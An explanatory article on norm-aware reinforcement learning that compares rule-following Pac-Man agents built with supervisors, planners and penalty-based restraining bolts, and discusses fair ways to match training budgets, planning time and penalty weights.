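# How to compare norm-aware reinforcement learning agents fairly: training budgets, metrics and baselines

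## Norm-aware agents and the Pac-Man tests

In norm-aware reinforcement learning, researchers train a software agent to do a task while following explicit social, legal or ethical rules. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for succeeding at the task, however it gets there, so the agent tends to break any rule when doing so earns more reward. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account of one method by its inventors, describes a self-driving car that avoids every collision but drives so oddly or rudely that nearby human drivers may react unsafely.

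The field is small, and much of the work comes from overlapping groups at TU Wien in Vienna. Their usual test is the arcade game Pac-Man with an added rule or two, most often a ban on eating ghosts. At least four kinds of method now have results on some version of this test, and papers print those results side by side. To judge these comparisons, a reader needs to know how the agents learn, which rules apply to them, and when each method intervenes.

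### How an agent learns

A reinforcement learning agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which in Pac-Man includes the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and the food still on the board. The agent takes one of the available actions, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. One action and the response to it make up one environment step, and one complete attempt at the task, such as a single game of Pac-Man, is an episode. The ghosts move at random, so the same move from the same position can turn out well in one game and badly in the next.

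A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions: for every state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a discount on the later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, typically around 0.9, that makes a reward now worth more than the same reward later. The agent learns by trying actions and shifting towards those that brought more reward, without being shown good moves. In Q-learning, a popular method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. After every step, it moves that estimate slightly towards the reward it just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the new state. After training, it takes the action with the highest Q-value.

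The original form of Q-learning stores one number for each state-action pair in a table, which is infeasible when there are very many states. Two algorithms avoid the table by using neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-values of all actions in a state and is trained on samples from a large store of recent steps. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network to output the action probabilities directly, and limits how much each update can change them.

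Nothing in this setup refers to rules, so an agent trained only on the task is norm-blind. A norm-blind Pac-Man that can tell when ghosts are edible learns to hunt them because eating a ghost is worth 200 points.

### Kinds of norm

Unlike ordinary safety constraints, norms describe ideal behaviour, which the agent may fall short of. A theory of norms therefore has to cover what the agent should do after violating a norm and when two norms conflict.

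An obligation requires the agent to do something or to keep something true, often only under a condition. It is usually written O(α | β), which reads "α is obligatory when β holds". A prohibition is an obligation with its content negated, F(α) = O(not α), so the rule that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts is an obligation to leave them uneaten. In the weak sense of permission, an agent may do whatever no rule forbids. These tests use the strong sense, in which a permission is an explicit exception to a broader ban. For example, Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost even though a general rule protects ghosts.

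*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of obligation with a deadline. The agent meets an achievement obligation by doing what it requires at least once before the deadline, and a maintenance obligation by complying in every state until the deadline. "Eat a ghost before your score reaches 100" is an achievement obligation. A ban on eating ghosts that lasts the whole game can be treated as a maintenance obligation, and some of the methods below handle only norms of this kind.

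Two norms conflict when the agent cannot satisfy both. For example, a Pac-Man agent that must eat a ghost before it scores 100 points, but must also never eat a ghost, will break one of the rules however well it plays, so someone has to decide which violation matters more.

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after the agent has broken another obligation. AIhub gives a driving example: a driver should keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind, but if the car behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front. In the Pac-Man version, a player who eats a ghost against the rules must then stand still for a turn. Such obligations are awkward for methods that express all the rules as one logical formula. If "never eat a ghost" and "if you eat one, stand still" are joined into a single condition, an agent that eats a ghost fails it whether or not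 it then stands still.

### The maze and its norm bases

*Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), by Noothigattu and colleagues, introduced the game in which Pac-Man must spare the ghosts. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), they trained one policy to maximise points and another on demonstrations of the desired behaviour. An "orchestrator" then mixed the two, and a single setting controlled how much Pac-Man favoured sparing ghosts over collecting points. The later papers keep the game but write the rule down instead of having the agent learn it from examples.

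*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) develops the game furthest. Its maze measures 5 × 18 cells and holds 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. Pac-Man can move north, south, east or west, or stop. He loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for each food pellet. Eating the last food pellet wins the game and adds 500 points, while colliding with a ghost loses the game and subtracts 500. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each.

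The highest possible score is 1,795: 550 points for the food, 500 for the win and 800 for eating both ghosts after each power pellet, minus 55 for the steps taken. This assumes Pac-Man makes no detours. A Pac-Man that spares every ghost can score at most 995, so its score looks mediocre however well it plays.

A norm base is the set of obligations, prohibitions and permissions that apply to an agent in one experiment. These are the main ones for the 5 × 18 maze:

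| Norm base | What it contains | Kind of norm it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Pac-Man must not eat any ghost | Prohibition |
| Vegetarian | The vegan rule, except that Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost | Permission as exception |
| Hungry | Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100 | Obligation with a deadline |
| HungryVegan | The hungry rule and the vegan rule together | Conflict |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | HungryVegan, plus a duty to stop for a turn after eating a ghost | Contrary-to-duty obligation |

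A sixth norm base, HungryVegetarian, adds the exception for the blue ghost to HungryVegan.

In HungryVegan the obligation to eat has priority, so the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost early in the game and none after that. The deadline is a score, and it is tight. A step that ends on food adds a net 9 points, so Pac-Man has to reach a power pellet and catch a ghost within about eleven pellets. It can also delay the deadline by wandering through empty cells, because steps without food lose points.

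### Where each method acts

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) leaves the trained agent unchanged and filters its moves while it plays. At every step, a normative supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the list of possible moves. It translates this into a deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission, and passes it to a theorem prover together with the norm base. Because the rule is about eating ghosts but the agent chooses only moves, the norm base also needs rules that link the two. For instance, going north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could reach the cell to the north on its next move. The prover works out which moves break a norm, the supervisor removes them, and the agent takes the remaining move with the highest Q-value. If every move breaks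 a norm, the supervisor scores each move by taking the number of norms that apply and subtracting the number that the move defeats. It then passes on the move with the highest score as the "lesser evil".

This filter checks only one move ahead, so Pac-Man can enter a corridor with a scared ghost approaching from each side and be left with no move that complies with the norms. The policy behind the filter was also trained without any norms, so the two can conflict. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues saw this when they added a rule that kept Pac-Man away from the power pellets. The policy sometimes ranked the blocked direction first and stopping second, so Pac-Man could stand still until a ghost ate it. They took this as an argument for learning the task and the norms together.

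In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) also correct a trained agent while it plays, but their method plans several moves ahead. Their policy fix is a sequence of up to k actions. The basic form minimizes worst-case violations over those steps and breaks ties by choosing the sequence closest to the agent's own preferences. For Pac-Man they used a softer form that combines violations and preferences into one total, with more weight on violations, so that the agent does not get stuck when every plan violates a norm.

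The planner uses answer set programming, in which the programmer writes down the rules of a problem and a solver finds solutions that satisfy them. One part of the program generates a series of moves for Pac-Man. Another checks the series against everything the ghosts could do, and a plan counts as clean only if no movement of the ghosts can make it violate a norm. This check takes a lot of computation, so the program can ignore whatever lies outside a window around Pac-Man. Adam and Eiter tried windows with a radius of 3 and 5 cells and plans of one to six steps. They observe that the normative supervisor amounts to their own method with a plan length of one and a window radius above two. They offer the fix as an interim measure for norms introduced after training, to keep an agent in use until someone has trained a new one.

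The planner's corrections can also serve as training material. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) build such corrections directly into the neural network that chooses the agent's actions. Lopez-Miguel describes this as reinforcement learning from demonstrations, a way of transferring rule-based knowledge to a neural policy. Like the policy fix, OFTEN-DEEPRL needs an abstract model of the game and covers only maintenance obligations, so it can express the vegan rule but not the hungry one.

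Normative restraining bolts (NRBs) act throughout training by changing the agent's reward. They build on the restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues (2019), which gives the agent a bonus whenever its behaviour satisfies a given formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, showed how this bonus goes wrong when a norm has a condition. The rule "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" is satisfied at every step the agent spends away from trees, so the agent keeps collecting the bonus there and has an incentive to dawdle.

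The worked example has a merchant who earns 50 points for each piece of wood or ore and another 100 for unloading it at a market, and who can also linger in a dangerous spot on the way. With γ at 0.9, no bonus works, because it has to exceed about 103 points before the merchant leaves the tree alone, but stay below about 60 points or the merchant does better by lingering than by finishing the journey.

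An NRB turns the scheme round and charges the agent for violations. Each norm gets a formula that describes its breach. For the vegan rule the formula is ♢(Pac-Man eats a ghost), where ♢ means "at some point". For the hungry rule it is ♢(score is 0 and (no ghost eaten U score is 100)), where U means "until": from a score of 0 onwards, Pac-Man eats no ghost until the score stands at 100. A small automaton follows each formula through the game, changing state as events occur, and reaches its final state at the moment of violation. The agent then loses a fixed number of points, the penalty weight of that norm, so that the reward it learns from becomes

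R′ = R − (sum of the penalty weights of all norms violated at this step).

After a violation the automaton resets, so eating a second ghost brings the same penalty as eating the first. Without the reset, an agent that had broken the rule once would face no further penalty for breaking it again.

The automata also record what has already happened in the game. Under HungryVegan, whether Pac-Man should chase a ghost depends on whether it has already eaten one, which the picture of the board may not show. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler therefore feed the neural network the current state of every automaton along with the state of the game, encoded either as 83 numerical features or as two consecutive images of the screen. The method works with both DQN and PPO, since both learn from whatever reward they receive.

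NRBs can handle the harder norm bases because each norm has its own penalty. A permission cancels the penalty for the act it exempts. When two norms conflict, their relative penalty weights influence which one the agent violates, so choosing the weights is a separate task. A contrary-to-duty obligation has its own penalty too, so a Pac-Man that has just eaten a ghost still loses points if it fails to stop. The drawback is that the norms become part of the policy, so the agent must be retrained when the norm base changes.

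### Why the results are hard to compare

When a method corrects an agent that has already been trained, its results depend partly on that agent. Adam and Eiter ran their planner on two norm-blind agents, one of which could not see whether ghosts were scared and so had learned to avoid them all. That agent hardly ever ate a ghost even without the planner, and the planner improved its compliance only marginally. A low violation count (the average number of violations per episode) with the supervisor or the policy fix is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the original agent broke the norm on its own. NRBs do not start from a trained agent. The nearest equivalent is a norm-blind agent trained separately with the same algorithm, and the difference between the two measures the effect of changing the whole course of training.

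The methods also require different prior knowledge. The supervisor needs hand-written rules for which moves count as eating a ghost, and the planner needs a hand-written model of how Pac-Man and the ghosts move. An NRB needs the violation formulas and a signal indicating which events have occurred. The agent has to learn the rest by playing, which takes more environment steps. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler acknowledge that their agents used more samples than OFTEN-DEEPRL and the policy fix, but they point out that planning makes each training step of those two methods considerably slower. A comparison by steps alone could well favour a different method than a comparison by computing time alone.

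Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler compared the methods only on Vegan and Vegetarian, because models of these norm bases already existed for the planning methods. That restriction is sensible, but it means the table doesn't test the main reason to use either an NRB or a policy fix. An NRB is mainly useful for handling deadlines, conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations, while a policy fix can take on a new norm without retraining.

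Even among Pac-Man tests, the boards differ. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues used the maze of Noothigattu and colleagues, which has 20 × 11 cells and 97 food pellets. Its top score is 2,170, or 1,370 for a player that eats no ghosts. Adam and Eiter used mazes of up to 28 × 27 cells, the largest with four ghosts. Scores from these boards are on different scales from those of the 5 × 18 maze. Violation counts are too, though less obviously, since ghosts are easier to avoid where there is more room.

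Norm bases with the same name can also contain different norms. In the work of Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, and in that of Adam and Eiter, a vegetarian Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost but no other ghost. In the work of Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, and in Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter's *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), the blue ghost is the only one it must not eat.

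## Matching the amount of training

Two methods tested in the same maze with the same norm base can still be hard to compare if one agent had far more training than the other. The training budget, meaning the resources researchers use to train one agent, has no natural unit.

### What to count

Most papers count environment steps. This measures how much experience the agent needed, which matters most where experience is slow or dangerous to collect, as on a real road. It matters less in a simulated game, where a step can take less than a millisecond. Episodes are a worse unit because their length changes during training. An agent early in training that runs into a ghost after ten moves plays many more games per million steps than one that clears the board.

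Network updates are a separate quantity. DQN can learn from each stored step many times, whereas PPO goes over a fresh batch a few times and then discards it. The number of updates per environment step is the updates-to-data ratio, σ. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied this ratio in value-based algorithms, the family that includes DQN. They found that the number of steps D an agent needs to reach a given return is roughly

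D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

Here D_min is the least experience the task requires at any σ, and α and β are constants fitted to the task. The computation needed is roughly

C(σ) ≈ 10 · N · B · σ · D(σ)

where N is the number of parameters in the network and B is the number of stored steps used in each update. Raising σ brings the steps down towards D_min and drives the computation up. An algorithm therefore has no fixed number of steps that it "needs" until someone has chosen σ. Rybkin and colleagues worked with simulated robots and did not test DQN, so their constants say nothing about Pac-Man, but DQN has the same setting. Network size matters too. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) treats the split between a larger network and more updates as a choice of its own, so two agents with equal numbers of updates may have used very different amounts of computation.

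*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises against reporting only the number of updates. A reader also needs the number of environment steps, the batch size, how many times the algorithm went over each batch, and whether it reused old data.

Computing time, in core-hours or GPU-hours, is easy to add up across methods but hard to reproduce. Even closely related methods run at different speeds. *β-DQN* (2025) timed several exploration methods for DQN on one machine. Plain DQN processed 870 frames per second and a variant called LESSON processed 234, so 20 million frames would take DQN about 6.4 hours and LESSON almost 24. Hardware and software add differences unrelated to the method. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) does not directly compare implementations in two programming frameworks, because their run times varied too much with the hardware.

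*FlashSAC* (2026) describes a more careful protocol that runs every experiment on identical hardware and times the environment and the learning algorithm separately. The environment takes the same amount of time for every method, so the separate timings show how much of a difference in running time comes from the algorithm.

*Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) avoids the hardware problem by counting decisions. Each decision includes representing the state, choosing an action, storing the experience and learning from it. This works there because both agents are forms of DQN and their decisions take about the same amount of computation. It would not work for a policy fix, where one decision can involve a logic solver searching several moves ahead. Planner calls need to be counted separately and reported with the plan length and window size, which largely determine how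 much computation a call takes.

When data and computation both have a price, Rybkin and colleagues combine them in one budget:

F = C + δ · D

where δ is the cost of one unit of data relative to one unit of computation. For a car that learns on real roads, δ is large. For simulated Pac-Man it is close to zero, because running the simulator is itself just computation. This puts steps, updates and hours on one scale, but it has no term for prior knowledge. A hand-written model of how ghosts move is neither data nor computation, and no exchange rate says how many steps it is worth.

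### Four ways to match

Researchers can hold one of these quantities equal across methods, or train each method until it meets some condition. Each choice helps a different kind of method.

| Matching rule | Which methods it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal environment steps | Methods that compute a lot per step, or that start from a hand-written model | Ignores computing time |
| Equal computing time | Methods with cheap steps, and well-optimised code | Changes with hardware and software |
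| Each method to its plateau | Slow learners that end up with good policies | Ignores cost, and someone must decide where the plateau begins |
| Cost to reach a set standard | Fast learners that level off just above the standard | Depends on the standard, and gives no figure for a method that never reaches it |

Matching agents by environment steps does not account for the extra computation that planning requires. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares MR.Q, which does no explicit planning, with Newt, which learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict future steps. Both trained for 10 million environment steps, but MR.Q reached high returns considerably earlier when training was measured in hours. In the Pac-Man comparison, matching steps would also favor OFTEN-DEEPRL, because its planner does extra computation during training.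 It would also let a tuned DQN gain ground by making more updates per step.

The ranking of algorithms can reverse when they are given equal computing time instead of equal numbers of steps. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained PPO, SAC (a value-based algorithm) and TD-MPC2 (which plans with a learned model) on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally reached strong performance in fewer steps than PPO, but PPO often reached it in fewer hours.

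Much of the reversal comes from the set-up. PPO collected experience from 2,048 copies of the environment at once, while SAC and TD-MPC2 each used their standard single copy. Hamed and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing parallel versions of SAC and TD-MPC2 next. Their plots also highlight the best of six runs on the time axis but the mean of six on the step axis. The result therefore shows that the ranking of common configurations reverses when training is measured in time rather than steps, but not that PPO is inherently faster.

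Equal time also gives the methods unequal amounts of experience. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that repair software, gives each variant 48 hours on an H100 GPU in its smaller comparisons. It notes that the variants complete different numbers of attempts in that time.

Some benchmarks set the budget by the underlying algorithm. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, gave methods built on PPO 2 million steps and methods built on SAC 1 million, arguing that PPO learns less from each step. On a simulated walking task, the PPO steps took 0.80 hours and the SAC steps took 1.60, so PPO had twice the experience but half the computing time. The rule works well when a modified algorithm is compared with its unmodified version, because both get the same budget, but less well when different algorithms are compared. Chen and colleagues also made an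 exception for two PPO-based methods, which kept the roughly 5 million steps of their official configuration. They argue that the original paper on those methods used the same unequal pairing. Keeping it makes the old result reproducible, but readers can't tell how much of any advantage comes from the extra 3 million steps.

Training each method to its plateau ensures that slow learners are not stopped too early. This approach suits a user who will train an agent once and run it for years. However, it does not account for the computation used, so a method with slightly fewer violations ranks higher even if it needs a hundred times the computation.

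The fourth rule sets a performance level and compares how much training each agent needs to reach it. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of this rule. It sets the threshold for each task at 99% of the best final performance that any run of any method achieved, and counts the steps an agent takes to reach it. Because this threshold depends on the best method in the comparison, adding a strong competitor can change every method's figures, a problem that a fixed threshold avoids.

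For norm-aware agents, the standard needs at least a minimum win rate and a limit on violations, since an agent that never moves breaks few prohibitions but wins no games. The exact limits can change which agents pass. Suppose a Vegetarian agent must win 85% of its games with at most 0.06 violations per game. In the results of Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, DQN passes with 10 million steps (89.92% wins, 0.0528 violations) and PPO passes with 20 million (87.68%, 0.0238). If the limit is 0.05 violations instead, only PPO passes. Anyone who uses this rule should choose the standard before seeing the results, or report how much training each agent needs to meet several standards.

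No single rule for matching training suits every reader, but a comparison can use several. *RISE-RL* (2026), which trains a small language model on writing tasks, does this with only three runs of the rival method. The new method is slower per update in its early phase, and its full training took 21.48 hours. The first rival run matched it by time, with 340 updates in 21.08 hours. The second, with 360 updates, matched the number of texts generated, and the third, with 400 updates, exceeded the new method in both time and texts. The new method scored 59.44, against 58.22 for the run matched by time and 57.68 for the run matched by texts, and the 400-update run brought no improvement. A lead that holds against all three runs probably does not come from the training budget. The same design would suit a comparison between NRBs and OFTEN-DEEPRL, with one NRB agent matched in steps, another in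 hours, and a third given more of both.

None of these rules, as usually applied, counts the computing time a method uses after training. A policy fix runs while the agent plays, so its planning time never appears in a training budget and needs to be reported separately.

### The Pac-Man budget experiment

Before running their main experiments, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler tested how much training their NRB agents needed. They set provisional penalty weights by hand, ran 12 trials for each norm base, and tried budgets of up to 20 million steps with both DQN and PPO.

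Vegan, the simplest norm base, needed the least training. DQN needed only 2.5 million steps on it and did slightly better than PPO. Vegetarian benefited from 5 or even 10 million steps. On Hungry, PPO performed well at 10 million steps, while DQN needed 20 million. PPO converged well at 20 million steps on HungryVegan and HungryPenaltyVegan, where DQN did much worse. On HungryVegetarian, PPO did better at the lower budgets, but DQN caught up at 20 million steps.

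The agents in the main results then trained for these numbers of steps:

| Norm base | DQN (million steps) | PPO (million steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None (norm-blind) | 20 | 20 |
| Vegan | 2.5 | 5 |
| Vegetarian | 10 | 20 |
| Hungry | 20 | 10 |
| HungryVegan | 20 | 20 |
| HungryVegetarian | 20 | 10 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | 20 | 20 |

This is closest to the plateau rule, with a budget chosen separately for each norm base and algorithm. It is a reasonable way to show what NRBs can do, but it makes some other comparisons harder. DQN is hard to compare with PPO, for example, because one algorithm had twice as many steps as the other on four of the six norm bases.

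The comparison with the norm-blind agent has a similar problem. The norm-blind DQN agent trained for 20 million steps and won 84% of its games, while the Vegan DQN agent trained for 2.5 million and won 93%. Extra training can't explain the Vegan agent's higher win rate, since it trained for an eighth as many steps. But the gap may not come entirely from the norm, because a norm-blind agent might play differently after 2.5 million steps than after 20 million. Training a norm-blind agent for only 2.5 million steps would settle the question and take little compute.

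After 20 million steps, the limit of the budget experiment, the DQN agent on HungryVegan still missed the deadline for eating a ghost in about 40% of games and won only 18%. DQN may be unable to learn this norm base with these settings, or it may need more steps, and an experiment that stops at 20 million can't distinguish the two. The experiment also set the budgets using provisional penalty weights, before a later search produced the final ones. An agent that faces a much larger penalty may learn at a different speed.

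The result on HungryVegetarian has the widest consequences. PPO was better at a low training budget, but DQN had caught up by 20 million. Researchers who stopped at these two points would have reported different conclusions, each correct for their own experiment.

Outside norm-aware learning, too, the ranking of algorithms can change with the amount of training. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) finds that the relative performance of algorithms on Atari games reverses between little data and plentiful data. It also argues theoretically that, for certain classes of problems, doing well with plentiful data trades off against doing well with little. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites experiments in which the ranking changed with the number of episodes. It endorses the view that the length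 of training should depend on the scientific question and on whether the learning curves have levelled off.

A comparison should therefore show learning curves, which plot performance at regular points during training, as well as the final figures. Norm-aware agents need at least two curves, one for the win rate and one for the violation count, because the two can improve at different times. For example, Pac-Man might learn to avoid scared ghosts long before it learns to clear the maze. The curves should come from test games played with learning switched off, since the violations an agent commits while exploring are a separate quantity. A second horizontal axis in hours would let readers apply either matching rule themselves.

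### What planning costs in steps

The Pac-Man papers contain enough timings for a rough conversion between learning and planning. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler report that 20 million steps take about 5 hours on a single Zen 5 processor core, which is 0.9 milliseconds per step for the game and the learning together. Adam and Eiter report that computing a policy fix for Pac-Man took at most 54 milliseconds on average. Five hours is 18,000 seconds, so at 54 milliseconds each it would buy

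18,000 ÷ 0.054 ≈ 333,000 planned steps.

One planned step thus costs about as much as 60 learning steps, and 20 million planned steps would take 300 hours.

This calculation is only illustrative, because Adam and Eiter used a server with two much older Intel Xeon processors, and their mazes were different. The 54 milliseconds is also the upper end of their averages, and short plans took far less time. On a single modern machine, the ratio could be well below 60.

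It does show why the share of steps that involve planning matters. If a method calls the planner on a fraction p of its training steps, and the planning comes on top of the ordinary cost, the average step takes about

0.9 + 54p milliseconds.

Planning on one step in 60 doubles the computation needed for training, and planning on one step in ten multiplies it by seven. Readers can't work out this increase from the number of steps alone, but they can if a paper also reports the number of planner calls.

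The time a planning call takes depends heavily on the plan length and the window. Adam and Eiter's clearest example is Gardener, a grid game in which the agent has to reach a target without killing plants or frogs. On a 100 × 100 grid with 250 of each, the policy without planning killed 6.8 living things per game. Four-step plans with a window radius of 3 cells cut this to 1.74, at an average of 469 milliseconds per move. Six-step plans with a radius of 5 took 14 times as long, at 6,528 milliseconds, and only reduced the kills to 1.68. Carrying out two moves of each plan before computing the next one halved the time and barely changed the number of kills. Since planning time can vary this much within one method, a comparison should plot violations against planning time for several settings.

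Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how fast the environment changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a network controller that takes 100 milliseconds to decide, which is fast enough to reroute traffic every five seconds but too slow to schedule transmissions in under a millisecond. Where a late decision does harm, researchers therefore need to report the slowest decision times as well as the average.

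Planning also makes testing slow. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler tested each policy on 10,000 games. The average score of a Vegan Pac-Man suggests that it takes around 100 steps per game, so each test takes about a million steps. A planner that needs 54 milliseconds per step would take 15 hours to run one test, whereas training the Vegan agent for 2.5 million steps takes under 40 minutes at the rate given above.

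### Counting prior knowledge

A table comparing training budgets should list each method's hand-written rules, models and formulas next to its training steps and hours. It should also list the features the agent uses to observe the game, which are easy to overlook.

The 83 features that Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler supplied include the location of the nearest food, which an agent trained on images has to work out for itself. With DQN on Vegetarian, agents trained on images committed about twice as many violations as agents trained on features (0.1005 per game compared with 0.0528). One reason is that scared ghosts turn pale, which makes the blue ghost hard to tell from the orange one. On the norm bases with conflicts, training from images did not produce good policies. Memory limits also forced the image agents to use a smaller store of past steps, so the features may not explain the whole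 difference. Still, learning from features gives a method an advantage over learning from images that step counts don't measure.

The quality of a hand-written model matters as much as its presence. Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, combined Q-learning with a planner in a game where the agent slides across a frozen lake and has to avoid holes. The planner's model was deliberately incomplete. It assumed that each move had a fixed outcome, although the ice was slippery, and it left out how a second moving character behaved. Planning sped up learning, but the agent struggled with the changing parts of the game that the model omitted. Penalties in the reward improved compliance, at the risk of slow learning or a poorer policy. A comparison that gives a planner a perfect model of the ghosts therefore measures the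 method at its best, and would be weak evidence of how it performs when nobody knows how the ghosts move.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that a method can look data-efficient because its simulator is simplified. The steps a planner takes inside its own model raise the same issue, because they don't count as environment steps even though they serve some of the same purposes.

Prior knowledge can't be converted into a fixed amount of training, but researchers can measure its effect in a particular experiment by running the same method with and without it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for knowledge of the norm itself. The benchmark puts a newcomer into a simulated community with a hidden rule, such as which door to leave by. The newcomer has to work out the rule from what others do and from the public sanctions for violations. In one reference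 condition, a language model receives the rule at the start. The gap between that agent and one that has to discover the rule measures how much knowing the rule helps on this task. A Pac-Man study could likewise test the planner with a correct model of the ghosts, a slightly wrong one, and one that leaves out ghost movement.

### Counting pre-training

The supervisor and the policy fix both start from a trained norm-blind agent, so their budgets should include that training. A paper that lists a policy fix as needing no training leaves out the step that takes the most computation. But the norm-blind agent needs training only once to work with any norm base that the planner can express, while an NRB agent has to train again for each one.

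Whether a policy fix needs less training than a separate agent for each norm base depends on how many norm bases there are. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler trained agents for six norm bases. Counting one agent per norm base, with the better algorithm for each, this took 82.5 million steps in total, or about 21 hours on one core. Their norm-blind agent took 20 million steps. But the planner handles only maintenance obligations, so the comparison is limited to two of the norm bases, Vegan and Vegetarian. Those two took 12.5 million steps with DQN, less than the norm-blind agent alone, although the norm-blind agent might have managed with fewer than 20 million, which was the largest budget tested. A policy fix therefore has no clear advantage in training time with one or two norm bases, but it would have a large one with twenty.

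A fair table lists the training done once separately from the training needed for each norm base, because a single total would depend on how many norm bases the authors happened to test. If a paper reuses an agent from earlier work, it should still report how much training that agent took.

Language models are an extreme case of this problem. In NormGym, the language-model agents have 200 steps to learn a norm, while the DQN agents train from scratch for a million steps on each norm, or 50 million for all 50. Measured in steps per norm, the language models look 5,000 times as efficient. That figure excludes their pre-training, which is far too large and too general to attribute to one benchmark. Li and colleagues made the norms arbitrary so that a model would be unlikely to know them in advance, but pre-training still helps a model read a description of the scene or guess a rule. The best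 language model achieved joint success, finishing the task with no violations, in 55.3% of test episodes.

This kind of comparison can still be useful to someone who has a pre-trained model and wants to know how much more training one more norm will take. It can't show that one way of learning is more efficient than another, because that requires agents with the same starting point.

### When a norm changes

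Whether a policy fix saves computation by avoiding retraining depends on how long the new norm stays in force. Let T be the computing time for retraining and c the extra time that planning adds to each step of play. The planner is cheaper as long as the agent takes fewer than

n = T ÷ c

steps before the norm changes again.

For Vegan, retraining with DQN takes 2.5 million steps, or about 2,250 seconds if time rises in proportion to steps. With c at 54 milliseconds, n is about 42,000 steps, or roughly 400 games. Beyond that point, the retrained agent uses less total computing time than the planner. For Vegetarian, which takes 10 million training steps, n is about 167,000 steps. If the planner needed only 5 milliseconds per step, n for Vegan would be 450,000 steps. These figures combine timings from the same two machines as before, so they are meaningful only as rough estimates.

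T can also be much larger than one training run. If the new norm requires a new search for penalty weights, researchers have to train hundreds of agents, and the break-even point comes proportionally later. For the planner, someone has to write the new norm into the logic program and perhaps extend the model of the game. The formula leaves out that work because it is prior knowledge. It also assumes that both methods comply equally well, which researchers have to establish separately.

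The decision depends on how long retraining takes as well as how much computing time it uses. A Pac-Man agent can be retrained within hours, but a system that takes long to train would have to stop operating or keep breaking the new norm until its replacement was ready. In that case a policy fix may be worth using well beyond the break-even point. A test of this interim use would change the norm partway through the experiment and add up violations, lost reward and computing time from then on. It would compare the planner alone, retraining alone, and the planner followed by the retrained agent.

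## Counting the effort spent on choosing penalties

Someone must decide how many points to deduct for each violation before an NRB agent can start training. Finding good penalty weights for the Pac-Man agents took far more computation than training the agents that appear in the results.

### Why the size of a penalty matters

Eating a ghost earns 200 points. With a penalty weight of 50, a Vegan Pac-Man still gains 150 points per ghost, so it goes on hunting. At 200 the gain disappears, but the agent has little reason to be careful. Suppose a short cut past a scared ghost carries a 1% risk of eating it. If the penalty weight is 300, eating the ghost costs a net 100 points. The risk then costs 1 point on average, which justifies a detour of one step. If the weight is 1,637, the same risk justifies a detour of about 14 steps. (These sums ignore discounting.)

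Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler chose a penalty weight of 1,637 for Vegan. Their curves show that violations and score both fall as the weight rises, then level off. Once they have levelled off, compliance is nearly perfect, the score is about as high as compliance allows, and changing the weight has little effect. The norm-blind DQN agent ate 3.7 ghosts per game and scored 1,490, while agents trained with the chosen weight ate 0.009 and scored 869. The difference of 621 points is smaller than the 742 points the norm-blind agent earned from ghosts.

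HungryVegan needs two weights, and they work against each other. Pac-Man can eat one ghost early, at a net cost of r_vegan − 200, or miss the deadline, at a cost of r_hungry. Leaving aside discounting and the risks of the chase, eating the ghost pays only if

r_hungry > r_vegan − 200.

In the search, raising either penalty generally reduced violations of its own norm, but setting the vegan penalty too high led to more missed deadlines, and high values of either penalty lowered the score. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues more generally that a penalty has meaning only relative to the task reward and the other penalties, so researchers have to choose all the weights together.

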